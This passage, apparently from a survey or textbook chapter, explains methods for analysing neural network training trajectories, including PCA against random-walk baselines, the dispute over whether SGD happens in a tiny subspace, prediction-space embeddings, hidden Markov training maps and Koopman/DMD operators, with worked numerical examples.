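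A language model also has no known teacher. The overlaps R measure progress towards a target that the theorist chose, and nobody can write down the corresponding directions for predicting the next word of internet text. One can still record the training trajectory and compute its principal components, the directions in which the weights vary most during training. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note that, in some solvable models, these components reveal the low-dimensional structure without any knowledge of the teacher.

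## Reducing the dimension of training trajectories

When researchers can't derive the right variables, they usually start with principal component analysis (PCA) of a recorded training run. Two or three directions tend to account for most of the movement of millions of weights, but PCA gives nearly the same result for a path with no structure.

### Principal component analysis of saved weights

The procedure has four steps.

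1. Save the weights at T moments during training. Write each set of p weights as a row of numbers and stack the rows into a T × p matrix.
2. Centre the matrix by subtracting from each column its average over the run.
3. Decompose the centred matrix into principal components. The first is the direction in weight space with the largest variance, the second is the direction with the largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on.
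4. Project each checkpoint onto the leading components. Each checkpoint then has two or three coordinates instead of p, and one can plot the run as a curve.

For a network with 25 million weights, the covariance matrix between weights would have over 600 trillion entries. In practice, researchers instead compute the inner products between checkpoints. With 500 checkpoints, these form a 500 × 500 matrix that contains the same information about the components.

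In the quadratic model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, gradient flow from (1, 10) gives the weights a = e^(−t) and b = 10e^(−0.01t). With evenly spaced checkpoints from t = 0 to t = 100, the variance is about 3.28 along b and 0.005 along a. The first principal component lies within one degree of the b axis and accounts for 99.9% of the variance.

That ranking depends on the recording window. If the recording stops at t = 5, the variance is 0.061 along a and only 0.020 along b, so the leading component lies mostly along a. The ranking also depends on how the parameters are scaled. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights are made ten times larger, the same relative change in them has 100 times the variance, even when the outgoing weights are reduced to keep the outputs the same.

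### Random walks look low-dimensional too

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk. Suppose the steps are independent and the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps. Two random directions in such a space are almost exactly at right angles. If each step has length 1, the inner product of the positions after s and t steps is therefore very close to the smaller of s and t, because only the shared steps contribute.

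PCA needs nothing but these inner products, so it gives the same result for practically every such walk. In a walk of n steps, the coordinate on component k follows the cosine curve cos(πkt/n), and its variance is proportional to 1/k². Since the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, component k holds a share of

6/(π²k²)

of the total variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Twelve components hold about 95%, although the walk has used a new direction at every step.

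Because cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1, plotting the second coordinate against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs give looping figures called Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the formula very closely. So even if training were pure noise, a plot of the weights should show a smooth arc, with three quarters of the variance in two components.

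Training is not purely random, so they also considered random walks with drift, momentum or a pull towards a minimum. A constant drift aligns the first component with the drift and leaves the others unchanged. Momentum makes no difference in the limit of a long walk. The pull has a larger effect. If each step removes a fraction α of the distance to the minimum, the walk behaves like a free one for roughly 1/(2α) steps when α is small, and then wanders at a fixed distance from the minimum.

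For SGD, α is the learning rate times the curvature. The free phase lasts about 50 steps with α = 0.01 and about 50,000 with α = 0.00001. In a recording of a few thousand steps, the trajectory stops spreading early along steep directions but keeps spreading along flat ones. The flat directions, along which changing the weights affects the loss least, therefore come to dominate the principal components.

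The comparison with real networks used a linear classifier and ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saved the weights at 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end of training. For ResNet-50-v2, the variances resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component was larger, especially at the end. This suggests a drift in a consistent direction over long stretches of training, the only structure the analysis found beyond the random-walk pattern.

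Low apparent dimension is therefore not evidence of structure without the same analysis of a random walk with matching step lengths and checkpoint times. Another check is to fit the components on the first part of a run and measure how much of the later movement they contain. For a random walk with equal noise in d dimensions, k components fitted on earlier steps contain on average a fraction k/d of the squared length of each new step. With ten components and 10,000 dimensions, this average is 0.1%, regardless of how much of the earlier movement the components explained.

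Nonlinear methods can also mislead. A diffusion map links recorded points that lie close together and derives coordinates from the network of links, so the analyst must choose a scale parameter that sets what counts as close. *Deep learning, stochastic gradient descent and diffusion maps* (2022) first seemed to show SGD settling into subspaces of lower and lower dimension, but this was because the scale parameter was fixed at the start and became too large as the steps shortened late in training. Once the scale was corrected, the dimension stayed roughly constant.

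### The tiny-subspace dispute

A second line of work starts from the curvature of the loss instead of the variance of the weights. In a classifier with k classes, the Hessian typically has about k large eigenvalues, and the rest are close to zero. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured the share of the squared gradient norm that lies in the subspace spanned by the k leading eigenvectors. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, and a convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In each case this share began low and soon rose close to 1.

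After roughly the first hundred steps, the ten leading eigenvectors also continued to span much the same subspace for long periods, whereas the subspace spanned by the next ten changed quickly. To first order, a gradient descent step with learning rate η lowers the loss by η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. If nearly all of g lies in the top subspace, a step confined to that subspace should lower the loss nearly as much, so Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly there. Had this been right, forecasts might have needed only ten coordinates instead of millions of weights.

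In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the suggestion by intervening in training. They used a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST-2, a sentiment classification dataset. They first trained each network with ordinary SGD until a moving average of the gradient's alignment with the top subspace exceeded 0.95. The alignment is the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace divided by the length of the whole gradient, so at 0.95 the top subspace holds about 90% of the gradient's squared length.

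From that point they compared three ways of continuing training. The first was plain SGD. The second, Dom-SGD, projected every update onto the top (or dominant) subspace, which they recomputed at every step. The third, Bulk-SGD, removed the dominant part of each update and kept only the small remainder, which lies in what they call the bulk subspace.

Dom-SGD stopped reducing the training loss and slowly raised it in the long run. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss about as well as plain SGD, despite discarding most of each update. The networks had not finished learning at the time of the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

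Noise from the small batches explains the alignment. When Song and colleagues switched from small batches to the full dataset at step 20,000, the alignment quickly fell to almost zero, and when they made the reverse switch, it quickly returned. Yet runs with and without the noise followed nearly the same path through weight space, so the direction of the gradient was a poor predictor of that path.

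They reproduce all this with a quadratic loss,

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

where each step uses one of two versions of the loss, chosen at random, that differ by the term ±100xy. The learning rate is 0.0001. At the point (0.01, 0.5) the full gradient is (10, 0.5), so its alignment with the steep x direction is 0.999.

Each step shrinks x by 10%, but the random term moves it by 0.005 in one direction or the other. These effects balance when the typical size of x is about 0.011. From then on, moving downhill in x lowers the expected loss by about 0.0125 per step and noise raises it by the same amount, so an optimiser confined to x would make no further progress on average. Meanwhile y shrinks by only 0.01% per step, but nothing reverses this, so y halves in about 7,000 steps.

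The linear argument fails in this example, even though the loss is exactly quadratic, because it leaves out how noise and curvature together raise the loss. Forecasts from the gradient norm fail for the same reason. The gradient-flow rule, dL/dt = −‖g‖², predicts that the loss at (0.01, 0.5) will fall by about 0.01 per step. Once x has reached its balance, the loss actually falls over 200 times more slowly on average. The error arises even with the exact gradient, computed on the whole dataset, because that gradient mostly measures how far noise has pushed the weights up the side of a valley.

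Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analyse the general quadratic case and find that there can be a range of learning rates at which dominant updates raise the loss and bulk updates lower it. For a single direction with curvature λ, displacement c and gradient noise of variance κ², the expected loss falls only if the learning rate is below

2λc² / (λ²c² + κ²)

In the example, once x has reached its balance, this limit along x equals the learning rate, 0.0001. Along y it is about 0.3. Deng and colleagues also show that, with a constant learning rate and a start far from the minimum, alignment first falls and then settles at a high level that depends on the noise and the spectrum of curvatures. Alignment can therefore be high because training is noisy in a steep valley, regardless of how much learning is left. Their proofs cover only quadratic losses with Gaussian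 noise.

The dominant directions remain useful for predicting instability. To speed up training, *BSFA* (2025) scales the dominant and bulk parts of each update separately. Changing the dominant part hardly altered the overall rate of convergence, though making it smaller made training smoother. Changing the bulk part had a marked effect on speed. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) also describes a trade-off between speed and stability, and blends the two kinds of update to manage it. According to *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations*, fluctuations in the dominant directions help to explain how sharpness changes during SGD. It therefore makes sense to log the two parts of the gradient separately, using the dominant part to forecast instability and the bulk part to forecast the loss.

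### Comparing predictions instead of weights

A more basic problem with using weights to learn from many runs at once is that networks with different architectures have different lists of weights, so they can't be compared in a common space. Even within one architecture, reordering the hidden units moves a network far away in weight space without changing what it computes. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) found that runs from different random initialisations do not share a few principal components in weight space. The fraction of variance in the leading components fell in proportion to the number of initialisations included.

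Mao and colleagues describe a network by the probabilities it assigns to each class for a fixed set of images. For the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, each network is a point in a 450,000-dimensional space, whatever its architecture. Two special points in this space are "ignorance", which assigns equal probability to every class, and "truth", which assigns probability 1 to every correct label.

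They measure the difference between two networks with the Bhattacharyya distance. If p and q are the probabilities that the networks give to the classes of one image, the distance for that image is

−log Σ √(p_c q_c)

with the sum running over the classes c, and the total is the average over images. Identical predictions have a distance of 0. The distance from a network to the truth is half its cross-entropy loss, so it is about 0.05 if the network gives every correct class a probability of 0.9, and 1.15 for ignorance with ten classes.

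The logarithm is essential with so many images. Some other distances, such as the Hellinger distance, depend on the product of the overlaps Σ √(p_c q_c) over all images. If two networks have an overlap of 0.99 on each of 50,000 images, the product is about 10⁻²¹⁸. Almost any two networks would then appear maximally far apart, and no structure would be visible.

The next step is intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), which starts from a table of distances between all pairs of networks. It centres the table and computes its eigenvectors, much as ordinary PCA does with inner products, but some eigenvalues can be negative. Squared differences along the corresponding coordinates are subtracted from the total squared distance, so two networks can lie far apart in a plot and still make nearly the same predictions. Including these coordinates allows the full set to reproduce every distance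 exactly.

Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. These included fully connected, convolutional, residual and attention-based networks and three optimisers, and they varied in learning rate, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random seed. The researchers saved each run at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 networks. They also ran a smaller experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They report the explained stress, which is how much of the centred distance table the leading coordinates reproduce.

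| Predictions on | Networks compared | First 3 coordinates | First 50 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 151,407 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 151,407 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet training images | 792 | 84% | 96% |

These percentages also need to be compared with those for random walks. Explained stress is based on squared eigenvalues, so it favours the leading coordinates even more than variance does. A single long random walk would score about 92% on its first three coordinates. But 2,296 independent walks would each move in different directions, and three coordinates would capture less than 0.1% of the whole collection. The result for the collection is therefore evidence that the runs have something in common, which a plot of one run cannot provide.

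The trajectories are alike partly because they start and end in similar places. Standard initialisations start close to ignorance, and successful training on CIFAR-10 ends close to the truth. To test how much these shared endpoints explain, Mao and colleagues built coordinates from only four points: ignorance, truth, and two averages of networks, one early and one late in training. These coordinates preserved the distances about as well as the original ones. The two averages matter because no run takes the shortest route from ignorance to truth. Along that route, a network would learn all images at the same rate, but real networks seem to learn the easy ones first.

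Mao and colleagues also trained networks on artificial data. When the networks started near ignorance, ten coordinates reached 87% explained stress, even for inputs that varied equally in all directions. With ten different starting points, the figure was 85%. They attribute the low dimension to both the structure of typical datasets and the common starting point. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) puts more weight on dataset structure, arguing from linear models that the task itself is low-dimensional.

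Mao and colleagues compared training runs at equal progress instead of equal time to find out what changes the path a network takes. They measured progress from 0 to 1, as the position of the point closest to the network on the shortest route from ignorance to truth. Architecture had the largest effect, with fully connected and attention-based networks following different paths from convolutional ones. The optimiser and batch size had the next largest effect, although paths with different learning rates and batch sizes were still quite similar. Weight decay and the random seed made little difference.

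Network size had little effect on the path, but a residual network with 43.9 million weights got further along it than one with 0.3 million after the same number of updates. Knowing the path from earlier runs therefore lets one forecast with some confidence which predictions a network will make next, but not when it will make them. Forecasting the timing requires a separate model of speed that accounts for the network's size and training settings.

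The shared path also describes runs that mostly went well. Mao and colleagues excluded some networks whose training had broken down numerically, which an early warning system would need to detect. In 370 of the runs they kept, the network was at some point only as accurate as guessing but made confident predictions, far from ignorance. More than half of the runs that deviated most later reached zero training error, so leaving the path is by itself a weak sign of failure.

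Coordinates built from only 50 of the 50,000 training images reproduced the distances between networks well, so one could track a network's position throughout a run with little compute by logging its predictions on a small fixed set of examples. For language models, the endpoint is unknown, because many different words can follow a given text and the loss therefore does not approach zero. Even on ImageNet, runs ended at a progress of about 0.9.

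### One number per network state

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, reduce each state of a network to a single number. They compute the distance between the weights at every pair of recorded steps, then use classical multidimensional scaling to place the steps on a line while preserving these distances as well as possible. With Euclidean distances, this gives the same coordinates as PCA, so the number is the state's position along the first principal component.

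At high learning rates training can be chaotic, so two runs with almost identical initial weights move apart exponentially. The rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent. To measure it, Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a network with 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs on MNIST by full-batch gradient descent. They took 50 random initialisations, made five copies of each with changes of at most 10⁻⁸ per weight, and measured how quickly the copies separated from the original. This test differs from measuring how much variance a single summary number explains.

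The exponents computed from the single number closely matched those computed from all 50,000 or so weights over a range of learning rates. By both measures, nearly all initialisations became sensitive to small changes at a learning rate of about 7.5. The network also needed the fewest steps to reach 90% test accuracy at that rate.

This agreement is not very surprising, because when two runs separate exponentially, the difference between them soon points mostly along the fastest-growing direction. Almost any fixed combination of the weights has some component along that direction, so the difference in its value between the two runs grows at the same rate. A randomly chosen combination might recover the exponent just as well, so it would be the natural baseline for judging the embedding.

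In a second test, Jiménez-González and colleagues measured when two nearby runs become unrelated, using a learning rate of 10. They recorded the step at which the separation in the embedding stopped growing exponentially (step 24 in the example they show) and compared it with the time at which the two test accuracy curves stopped being correlated. Across initialisations, the two times had a correlation of 0.69, so either one accounts for about half of the variance in the other. They argue that the accuracy curve is the less reliable measure, which is plausible because very different weights can have the same accuracy.

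For forecasting, the separation time is more useful than the embedding, because it limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weights. If the error in the initial weights grows tenfold every four steps, measuring them 100 times more precisely extends the forecast by only eight steps. Aggregates such as the final loss may remain predictable for much longer. The embedding, in its basic form, also requires the distances to later steps, so it cannot be used to monitor a run in progress.

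### Directions that explain variance and directions that predict

PCA ranks directions by how far the weights have moved along them, but forecasting requires ranking them by how much a difference along each one will affect later training. The two rankings can be almost opposite.

In the small quadratic model, the direction a holds about 0.15% of the variance recorded from t = 0 to t = 100, but accounts for 98% of the fall in the loss during the first unit of time. Moving a from 0 to 3 in a network at (0, 10) raises the loss from 0.5 to 5, but changes the coordinate along the first principal component by only about 0.03. A description that keeps only this component therefore cannot explain the rise in the loss.

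The same problem is more serious in the teacher–student networks, because discarding low-variance directions may remove the tiny differences between hidden units that determine when the plateau ends. Weights can also drift far along flat directions, and the leading components then mostly capture this movement, even though it doesn't affect the loss.

Describing trajectories by predictions instead of weights removes part of the difficulty, because it ignores weight changes that don't affect the outputs. In the analysis by Mao and colleagues, the first coordinate mainly reflects the distance to the truth, which is half the loss. But small differences in current outputs can still affect later training, and networks with equal outputs can learn at different speeds, as rescaled ReLU networks do.

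One can also look for predictive directions directly, using the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial weights. It shows which small changes to the initial weights grow during training, which shrink and which pass through almost unchanged. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that restricting training either to about 750 directions in which changes grow or to about 1,000 in which they shrink did little harm to the final test loss. When restricted to the remaining directions, SGD made no progress. The paper calls these remaining directions the bulk, but they are not the same as the Hessian's bulk directions, in which Song and colleagues found that learning happens.

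This matrix is hard to compute for a large network because it has one row and one column per weight and requires differentiating through the whole run. It is also available only after the run ends. One can instead fit a model to the sequence of reduced coordinates, which needs less computation, and keep the coordinates that improve its forecasts on new runs, even if they explain little of the variance.

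## Fitting hidden states and linear operators to training records

A log of summary variables is a time series, and researchers have applied two standard time-series models to neural network training. A hidden Markov model assigns each moment of a run to one of a few states and estimates how likely the run is to move from one state to another. A linear operator is a matrix that turns the current values of the variables into the next ones. Both can describe finished runs well, but there is little evidence that either can forecast how a new run will end.

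### From logged metrics to a path through a few states

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can take very different amounts of time to succeed. To find out how these runs differ internally, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, computed 14 metrics from the weights at each checkpoint. Three measure size and sparsity: the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the L2 norm (the weight norm described earlier) and the ratio of the two. Six are the mean, median and variance of the weights and of the biases. The other five describe what the weight matrices do to their inputs: the trace, the largest singular value, the ratio of these two, and the mean and variance of the singular values. None of them requires data, gradients or the loss.

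Because the metrics have different scales, Hu and colleagues standardise each one within each run by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over at most the first 1,000 checkpoints. If a norm rises from 10 to 20 in one run and from 100 to 200 in another, at the same pace, the two standardised curves are identical. The model is therefore fitted to the shape of each curve but not its level. The averages include later checkpoints, so this procedure doesn't work on a run in progress.

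A hidden Markov model assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of K unobserved states. A table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state between checkpoints, and a Gaussian distribution for each state, with its own mean and covariance matrix, describes the metrics expected in that state. The Baum–Welch algorithm fits the table and the Gaussians. It starts from a guess, computes the probability of each state at each checkpoint, uses these probabilities as weights to re-estimate the means, covariances and transition probabilities, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

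More states always allow a closer fit to the runs used for fitting, so Hu and colleagues choose K with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = (number of parameters) × log(number of observations) − 2 log(likelihood)

where lower is better. With 14 metrics, each additional state adds 14 means and up to 105 variances and covariances, so it has to improve the fit considerably. They compute the criterion on the 20% of runs left out of the fitting, and it selects between three and six states depending on the task. K-means clustering, which ignores the order of the checkpoints, needed 10 to 16 clusters for the same runs.

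Once every checkpoint has a state, a training run can be described as a path through the states. Hu and colleagues draw the states as points and the observed transitions as arrows, and call the result a training map. To label an arrow, they find the three metrics that most strongly affect the probability of the new state, and report how much each metric's mean differs between the two states.

### Detours on the way to a solution

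The clearest example is a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113. It fits its training examples early but gives correct answers for new ones only much later, a pattern known as grokking. All 40 runs start in state 1 and reach a low loss in state 3, but Hu and colleagues found three ways of leaving state 1.

| Transition | Runs | Metrics that mark it | Change in L2 norm, in standard deviations | Average epochs to converge |
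|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | Weight variance, L2 norm, L1 norm | −1.68 | 1,810 |
| 1 to 2 | 34 | L2 norm, L1 norm, mean singular value | −0.59 | 2,950 |
| 1 to 5 | 4 | L2 norm, L1 norm, weight variance | −2.08 | 5,450 |

The fastest runs had an intermediate drop in the L2 norm, which Hu and colleagues call "just-right". This pattern comes from only two fast runs and four slow ones, so it may not hold with more seeds.

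They call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and if spending more time in it goes with slower convergence. To check the second condition, they fit a linear regression that predicts each run's convergence time from the share of its checkpoints in each state. Convergence time is the first moment when accuracy on held-out examples passes a threshold, such as 0.9 for modular addition. A positive coefficient means that more time in the state goes with later convergence. States 2 and 5 are detours by this definition, although nearly every run passes through state 2.

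Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on each of three other tasks. In sparse parities, where the answer depends on 3 of 40 bits, slow runs pass through an extra state with a higher L2 norm, while fast runs skip it and their L2 norm falls. In image classification on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, all runs follow the same path. On CIFAR-100, the L1 and L2 norms rise at every transition.

Removing batch normalisation and skip connections from the CIFAR-100 network made its map fork. In 29 runs the network took a transition marked mainly by a fall in the L1/L2 ratio, and these runs converged after 3,530 steps on average. In 12 runs it took a transition marked by rising norms and singular values, and these averaged 7,260 steps. (At least one run took both.) Conversely, adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches made modular addition converge about 30 times faster, and all runs then followed a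 single path. These interventions show that forks in the map are associated with unstable training setups, but not that steering a run away from a detour state would speed it up.

The map can also reveal differences between runs that don't show up in the loss. Among five training runs of the language model BERT, the average weight initially rose in one group and fell in another, although the loss fell at about the same rate in both.

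### Do the states forecast unseen runs?

The regression explains 98% of the variance in convergence time for modular addition, 96% for sparse parities and 91% for the altered CIFAR-100 network. For the ordinary CIFAR-100 and MNIST networks, where every run takes the same path, it explains less than 10%. Hu and colleagues say that this is not forecasting. The shares of time in each state are only available once the run is over, and they can already include the convergence time. If a run converges at about the time it enters state 3, the share of checkpoints before state 3 is roughly the convergence time divided by the length of the run.

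*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the best test so far of how well hidden states predict training behaviour. It extends Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, to ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and fits a five-state model at each size. In 48 of the 50 runs, the network passed through the states in a fixed order.

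The other two runs, both at 410 million parameters, had spikes in the loss and finished with worse accuracy. They moved to a state marked by a larger spread of singular values and never made a transition marked by falling weight norms. They departed from the usual order of states long before their benchmark scores fell, so the states might give an early warning.

Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts final accuracy from the number of checkpoints in each hidden state. At 410 million parameters it explains 99% of the variance, but this depends heavily on one failed run whose result was far below all the others. With only ten runs and five counts that add up to a fixed total, even counts unrelated to accuracy would explain about 44% on average. The regression explains 41% at 70 million parameters and only 3% at 160 million.

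States fitted to the 31, 70 or 160 million parameter models worked nearly as well when van der Wal and colleagues applied them to the largest model, explaining at least 96% of the variance. States from the smallest model explained only 18%. This shows that the definitions of the states can transfer between sizes. However, the regression used the final results of the same ten runs it was predicting. When they used only the early part of each run, the prediction failed. They needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, by which time 84% of the computation is done and there is little left to forecast.

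The forecasts may be weak partly because the model assumes the same probability of leaving a state at every checkpoint, however long the run has been there. In the smallest Pythia models, one state lasts about 34 checkpoints, or 34,000 steps. Under this assumption, the length of stay should have a standard deviation of about 33 checkpoints, but the times at which runs enter and leave the state vary by only 2,000 to 4,000 steps between seeds. The learning rate follows the same schedule in every run, which may explain why the transitions happen at such similar times. A model that included the step number or the learning rate could probably predict their timing much better.

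### Nonlinear training as a linear operator

A discrete state omits the exact values of the metrics. Methods based on Koopman operator theory keep them and look for functions of the weights that evolve linearly, even though the weights themselves do not.

Let T be the rule that turns the weights θ into the next weights, and let g be any function of the weights, such as a summary variable. The Koopman operator U turns g into the function that gives its value one step later:

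Ug(θ) = g(T(θ))

This operator, U, is linear for any T, because the next value of 2g + 3h is always twice the next value of g plus three times the next value of h. But U acts on all functions of the weights, so it has infinitely many dimensions. U becomes practical to use when there is a short list of functions in which each function's next value is a weighted sum of the present values of the functions in the list. Such a list is a closed set of summary variables with a linear rule.

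Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates that rule from data.

1. Record the chosen variables at equally spaced times, and write each set of values as a column x₀, x₁, …, x_T.
2. Form two matrices, Z from the columns x₀ to x_(T−1), and Z′ from the columns x₁ to x_T. Each column of Z′ is one step later than the matching column of Z.
3. Find the matrix A for which AZ is closest to Z′ in the least-squares sense. The solution is A = Z′Z⁺, where Z⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Z.
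4. Compute the eigenvalues of A. At each step, the pattern belonging to an eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λ, so it decays if the absolute value of λ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues gives an oscillation.

With more variables than recorded times, many different matrices fit perfectly, so researchers usually project the data onto a few leading directions first.

The quadratic model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 shows how this works. The loss L and the squared gradient norm G are quadratic functions of the weights, but under gradient flow they obey the linear equations derived earlier. Starting from weight errors of 1 and 10, their values at times 0, 1 and 2 are

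L = 1, 0.558, 0.490
G = 1.010, 0.145, 0.028

The first two columns form Z and the last two form Z′. Solving for A gives

new L = 0.989L − 0.427G
new G = 0.017L + 0.127G

The eigenvalues are 0.980 and 0.135, which are e^(−0.02) and e^(−2). Decay rates are twice the curvatures because L and G depend on squared errors. Three noiseless measurements are therefore enough to recover both curvatures without using the weights.

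If only the loss is available, its previous value can take the place of the gradient norm:

new L = 1.116L − 0.133 × (previous L)

Adding past values to the list of variables is a standard technique called time-delay embedding. It helps when the present values alone don't determine what happens next.

Measurement noise makes the fast rate hard to recover. The fast part of the loss falls below 0.001 soon after time 3, so if each reading has an error of that size, a recording made after that contains almost no information about the second eigenvalue. Power-law loss curves are also hard to fit, because their rate of decay changes over time. A loss proportional to 1/t is multiplied by 0.909 between times 10 and 11 but by 0.990 between times 100 and 101. A fit with only a few eigenvalues will therefore give different eigenvalues for different parts of the same run.

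### Comparing runs by their eigenvalues

*Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023) uses Koopman eigenvalues to decide whether two training processes are equivalent. It treats them as equivalent if they are topologically conjugate, meaning that a continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. The paper cites a theorem stating that two systems are conjugate exactly when their Koopman eigenvalues agree, provided each settles at a stable fixed point. Reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the eigenvalues, so this comparison avoids one problem with comparing weights directly.

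Estimated eigenvalues of two processes never agree exactly, so Redman and colleagues pair them to minimize the total distance between the two sets. To judge whether this distance is large, they randomly swap paired eigenvalues between the sets and recompute it. If hardly any of 100 shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, the difference is probably not due to chance.

The first test compared two optimisation algorithms, online mirror descent and online gradient descent, which are equivalent under a known change of variables. In 25% of the shuffles, the distance was at least as large as the real one, so the method found no significant difference. When either algorithm was compared with the bisection method, which works quite differently, no shuffle gave a distance as large as the real one. This is a useful check, but the problem had only two variables.

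The results for neural networks are more mixed. Redman and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 units on MNIST, 25 of each width. The eigenvalues for widths 10 and 40 were similar, while those for width 5 looked different. They conclude that going from 5 to 10 units changes the training dynamics, whereas going from 10 to 40 mainly adds capacity. A statistical test of the distances supports this conclusion, but the shuffles do not, since 55% of them gave a distance between widths 5 and 40 at least as large as the real one. To keep the matrices the same size, they also used 64 past values for the narrowest networks and 8 for the widest, and this difference could itself affect the eigenvalues.

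To study early training, Redman and colleagues divided the first epoch into windows of 100 steps and compared the windows for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. In both cases the first window differed most from the others, and the dynamics became similar from one window to the next after about 600 or 700 steps. The two networks' dynamics differed in each of the first four windows, where at most 4% of the shuffles gave a distance as large as the real one. Redman and colleagues attribute this difference to architecture, but the networks were also trained on different data.

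Redman and colleagues compared ordinary transformers learning modular addition, which grok, with transformers whose weight norm they held constant, which do not. The most interesting result for prediction is that the eigenvalues differed in the first 100 steps, when the test losses were almost the same. The ordinary networks had a complex pair with absolute value above 1, which indicates a growing oscillation, while the constrained networks had a pair at about 1.

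The eigenvalues might make it possible to identify grokking before it happens. However, the experimenters fixed the weight norm, which could change the eigenvalues whether or not it also prevents grokking. A better test would compare runs with identical settings that generalise at different times, such as the 40 modular addition runs of Hu and colleagues.

### How far recent updates predict the next ones

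Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, measured how well the recent movement of the weights predicts their next movement, whereas the eigenvalue comparisons involve no forecasts. They used 30 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, combining five architectures with six optimiser settings, and public checkpoints of Pythia models. Checkpoints were one epoch apart for the classifiers and 1,000 steps apart for Pythia. They used five past updates to try to predict the total movement over the next five intervals.

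A simple measure of predictability is sign agreement, the share of weights whose latest update has the same sign as their net movement over the next five intervals. It is 1 for weights that drift steadily and 0.5 for a random walk. A value below 0.5 suggests that weights tend to reverse their latest update, which is also a kind of predictability. For example, suppose a weight fluctuates around a fixed value, with an independent Gaussian deviation x at each checkpoint. The latest update is x₀ − x₋₁ and the next movement is x₅ − x₀. Because x₀ appears with opposite signs, the two have a correlation of −½. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, sign agreement is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which here gives 1/3.

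A second measure, the future residual, is the length of the part of the next movement that no combination of the five past updates can reproduce, divided by the length of the whole movement. As with the random walks described earlier, five directions capture about 5/16 of the squared length by chance in a group of 16 weights, which leaves a residual of about √(11/16) = 0.83. The measured median for groups of 16 from the large weight matrices was 0.815, so most of these groups were hardly more predictable than chance.

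For the third measure, Wang and colleagues fitted DMD to the past updates, summed the next five predicted updates and computed the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual movement. Because the DMD prediction is a combination of past updates, its cosine cannot exceed √(1 − residual²). A residual of 0.83 limits it to about 0.56. The same limit applies to any predictor that only combines these updates.

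Biases and normalisation parameters were easier to predict than the large weight matrices. Their sign agreement was higher in 29 of 32 runs, and their DMD predictions were better in all 32. They were also easier to predict at each of the 246 Pythia checkpoints compared. However, these parameters make up only a small fraction of a network's weights.

Some groups of weights within the large matrices were predictable. When Wang and colleagues grouped weights by their role, for example by attention head, about 6% of the measurements had a residual at least 0.3 below the chance level. Most of these groups were predictable only temporarily, and different groups became predictable later in training. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, sign agreement for the large matrices quickly fell below 0.5, so their weights were more likely to reverse direction than to keep moving in the same direction.

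With groups of 16 weights and a threshold of 0.7 for the residual, 31% of the groups from the large matrices counted as predictable. About 25% still did in a null baseline where Wang and colleagues reassigned weights to groups at random. Random regrouping leaves each weight's history intact, so it tests whether the weights in a group move together, not whether their past predicts their future at all. For that second question, the random-walk value of 0.5 for sign agreement is a better reference.

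Sign agreement also correlated strongly (0.98 across the image classifiers) with how directly the weights moved over the next five intervals. This is mostly a check that the measure works, because both quantities use the same future movement. The correlation doesn't show that predictable weights lead to better training, and Wang and colleagues found that optimisers with good final accuracy could have either high or low predictability.

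### Assumptions and validation

All three approaches assume some form of locality in time. In a hidden Markov model, the next state depends only on the current one, and variation within a state counts as noise. DMD keeps the exact values and can include past ones, but assumes they are the sum of a fixed number of patterns that grow, decay or oscillate independently. Redman and colleagues also assume that training is not chaotic, which may fail at the high learning rates where Jiménez-González and colleagues found that neighbouring runs diverge exponentially. Wang and colleagues refit their predictors at every point they test, so each fitted rule has to hold for only about ten intervals.

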